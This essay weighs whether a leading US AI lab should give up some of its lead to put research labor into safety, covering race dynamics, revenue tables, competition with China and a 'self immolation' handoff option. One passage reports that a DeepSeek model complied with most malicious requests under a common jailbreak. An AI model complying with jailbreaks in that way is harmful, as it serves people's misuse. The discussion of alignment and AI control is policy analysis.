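A lab that falls a month or two behind another US lab would probably keep most of its revenue and much of its influence. It could lose far more if the lab that overtakes it is reckless, or if the winner can shut everyone else out. People who argue against moving research labor to safety usually assume that at least one of these conditions holds.

### The case for a careful leader

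Supporters of staying ahead think that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, so it should be somebody careful. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that a lab has more influence when it is ahead, because others take a proposal to call off the race more seriously when it comes from whoever is winning. He expects that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to hire and raise money. He also thinks some companies close behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see a pause as an opportunity.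 No rival clearly sped up during the short pauses of 2026, but rivals might during a long one.

Being first also lets a lab put a dangerous capability in defenders' hands before attackers have it. The best example in *2028*, Anthropic's paper on competition with China, is Mythos Preview. With early access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government would have had it first and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But this example doesn't show that Anthropic had to be first. OpenAI later limited its strongest security model to approved customers, so it might have given defenders a similar head start if it had been first.

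A leader can also study dangerous models before anyone else. Karnofsky notes that some risks may not appear until AI is highly advanced, and a lab with weaker models can't examine them. Anthropic fears that a lab that pauses will lose its ability to do safety research, and this could well happen to a lab that stopped for years or ran out of money. But a lab one month behind would only have to wait a month to study the same kind of model.

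Anthropic's history suggests that a lab can set norms without being the leader. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the top model. Within a few months, Anthropic says, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Those frameworks were easy to adopt, though, and a practice that set a rival back by months might not spread so easily, even if the lab promoting it were in the lead.

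### Every lab can tell itself this story

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

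Coxon thinks a lab should try to solve alignment at top speed only if it is extraordinarily confident that there is no better way. Calcalist's *“Gambling with our lives”* quotes him as calling such an attempt a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack".

Every lab can believe that it is the most careful, but at most one can be right. If three labs race because they each believe this, at least two are wrong, and their racing leaves the third with less time to be careful.

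Coxon's evidence about Anthropic is thin. He had worked there for only four months and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He fears that it will cut corners or skip oversight under pressure, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helps justify pressing ahead. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say this, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

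Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thinks Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

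These statements weaken the case for putting being first above everything else. A careful lab's win makes the world safer only if its care lowers the risk, and its own experts say they don't yet know how to make superintelligence safe. A lab that knows this may still be more willing than its rivals to stop in time. But it couldn't use its lead well until it finished the missing research, which is a reason to move labor to safety.

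Outsiders also largely have to trust that a lab is being careful. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, one critic says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression, though he thinks committing to pause unilaterally was never a good idea.

### What second place keeps

In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic might list its shares at a valuation near $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. We can infer little from these valuations about how much value the losing lab would keep. Investors could arrive at them by expecting both labs to win big, or by expecting a single winner worth $3 trillion and giving Anthropic a two-thirds chance of being that winner and OpenAI a one-third chance.

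Revenue is better evidence. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although OpenAI had the top public model for most of that quarter. One quarter is limited evidence, but customers clearly didn't all move to the lab with the top model.

How much a lab loses from a delay depends on how the market rewards speed. The next table compares a 0.6-month delay, caused by moving five percentage points of compute to safety, with a 4.1-month delay, caused by halving research. The top row describes a leader 1.7 months ahead. The other rows apply Gan's contest formula to three evenly matched labs, where a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5.

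| How the market rewards speed | Expected payoff lost from a 0.6-month delay | Expected payoff lost from a 4.1-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever finishes first takes everything | None | All of it |
| One winner takes everything, but speed only improves the odds | 3% | 19% |
| The winner's prize is half the total value (Gan's main case) | 1.5% | 10% |
| The winner's prize is a tenth of the total value | 0.3% | 2% |

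If the first lab to finish takes the whole market, the leader loses nothing by moving some research labor to safety, unless it moves so much that a rival finishes first, in which case it loses the whole market. To judge how much it can move, the leader has to know how far ahead it is, and public benchmarks can't measure that to within a month.

In the other rows, every day of delay causes some loss, but a small diversion never causes a large one. Shareholders would still notice a loss of 1.5 percent, which is $30 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. Nobody has measured how strongly speed affects the odds, so the percentages illustrate the pattern and are not a forecast.

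In *2028*, Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. That claim is about countries, but if it also holds for companies, the lower rows are the better guide. The upper rows would apply if the first lab to build superhuman AI could use it to lock out its competitors.

### Choosing to be overtaken

Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap for *AI 2040* includes an option they call "self immolation", in which the leading lab stops making its models more capable and lets a rival pass. It moves all its resources to safety and to preparing for the handoff of control to AI, then gives its methods to whichever lab eventually makes that handoff. By giving up its lead, the lab also shows governments and competitors that it takes the danger seriously.

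Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that rivals would implement the methods successfully, but they add that this doubt may be self-serving because it gives a lab a reason to keep racing. They also think a lab is quite unlikely to choose this option, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. Even so, they find it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right choice. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though others would have taken the objector's place.

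Whether rivals adopt a safety method probably depends on how much it would burden them. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to use an alignment method if it is easy to use, but not if it would slow them down a lot while they are racing hard. For example, a lab could easily pass on a better set of training data, but it couldn't persuade a reckless rival to copy a six-month pause. Karnofsky, on the other side of the debate, makes the related point that Anthropic's practices would be poorly suited to other companies if it ignored business needs. A lab that may lose its lead therefore has a reason to develop methods that are easy to use and to share them before a rival overtakes it.

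Karnofsky is also less hopeful about what a pause would signal. He describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. A lab that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in the future, depending on the evidence and the political situation, but he doesn't want to promise one. The signal would be strongest if the lab could let outsiders test a dangerous model.

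*AI 2040* recommends a future in which no lab needs to be first. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo among its six authors. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their preferred plan is a verified deal between the US and China that lets several companies in several countries reach comparable capability. Frontier training centers would have to publish their methods, including those for alignment, so a lab would have no safety secrets to pass on and few technical secrets to protect. But only governments can make such a deal, and until they do, a lab has to decide how much its lead matters.

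### Does China change the answer?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reports. In *2028*, Anthropic warns that an authoritarian government could use AI for surveillance, repression and war, and would no longer need large numbers of people to enforce its rule. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the US has a large lead.

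Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. In 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for US models. These figures mostly concern misuse by people, and they don't show whether a Chinese lab would be more likely to lose control of its own AI.

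If a US lab falls behind another US lab, however, the lead stays in the US. Suppose the leader is 1.7 months ahead of the next US lab and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it halves its research and finishes 4.1 months late, the second US lab takes the lead. The US has then lost only 1.7 months and is still more than six months ahead of China. The risk of losing the lead to China is therefore a much stronger argument against a slowdown by all US labs than against a diversion by one.

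Even the country as a whole can lose little ground by spending on safety. Astral Codex Ten estimated that testing a model for dangerous capabilities would cost a company about $25 million, while training GPT-6, then unreleased, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs suggested that delays and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. Astral Codex Ten added another 1 percent for future rules, which would reduce a tenfold US advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

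That estimate covers testing and reporting rules, which are much cheaper than moving research labor. But the same arithmetic works for a diversion. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. If the lead in time depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage, a cut by every US lab would have these effects:

| Compute that every US lab gives up | Remaining US advantage | Lead lost |
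|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9-fold | 0.5 to 1.1 months |
| 50% | 5-fold | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

The US would stay ahead in the first two rows, but the last would use up most or all of its measured lead of four to eight months. Astral Codex Ten concedes that many small burdens could together decide a close race. The US might also start with a smaller advantage. If it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, the US advantage in new compute could fall to about twofold, and halving research at every US lab would then leave the two countries level.

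Export controls therefore matter far more to this contest than a modest diversion does. Astral Codex Ten calls it odd that some of the people who warn most loudly that safety rules will help China also support selling it chips. If the US takes safety seriously, people in China who want their own labs to be careful may also find it easier to win that argument.

Being first also matters less if China is competing mainly on how it uses AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, China plans to accept models that are a year or two behind and put them into factories, robots and weapons faster than the US does. Anthropic agrees that faster adoption could outweigh better models. On that view, a month's difference between models hardly matters. But it could matter a lot if one side reached superintelligence while the other was still approaching it, because AI that far ahead might outweigh any number of robots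 and drones.

Anthropic also worries that a close race with China would push companies to release models without proper precautions. The leading US labs are already in a much closer race with each other, and a longer lead over China wouldn't relieve the pressure from that race.

### How much does the rival's care matter?

Suppose a lab has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, and its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Moving labor to safety lowers both numbers. If only the winner's AI is dangerous, the diversion makes the world safer when:

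fall in own risk > (fall in chance of being first ÷ new chance of being first) × (rival's risk − own risk)

The right-hand side is the harm from letting the rival win more often. The table shows how many percentage points the lab's own risk has to fall to offset that harm.

| Risk if the rival finishes first | Lab's chance of being first falls from 60% to 58% | Lab's chance of being first falls from 60% to 50% |
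|---|---|---|
| 20%, as careful as the lab | Any reduction is enough | Any reduction is enough |
| 30%, somewhat less careful | 0.3 | 2 |
| 60%, reckless | 1.4 | 8 |

The inputs are invented, but they show when the careful-leader argument works. Under Gan's equations, moving five percentage points of compute to safety would lower this lab's own risk from 20 to about 15 percent. That is enough to offset the lost ground everywhere except in the bottom right-hand corner, where the rival is reckless and a short delay greatly reduces the lab's chance of winning. There, the move would raise the overall risk from 36 to 37.5 percent.

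Sharing the safety methods could reverse even that result. If the reckless rival adopted enough of them to cut its risk from 60 percent to below 57 percent, the diversion would make the world safer.

Deliberately letting the rival win is much harder to justify. The shared methods would have to cut a reckless rival's risk from 60 percent to below 36 percent, and a somewhat less careful rival's from 30 percent to below 24 percent. With an equally careful rival, any improvement would be enough. Reckless rivals are also the least likely to adopt the methods, so letting a rival win makes the most sense when the nearest competitor is already careful.

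The formula probably overstates the value of being first, because labs that finish later can also cause a catastrophe. A lab may also misjudge its rival. If the rival's true risk is 30 percent but the lab believes it is 60 percent, the lab in the right-hand column would reject a diversion that lowers its own risk by five points, even though two points would have been enough to justify it. The "excessive paranoia" that Coxon describes could cause this mistake.
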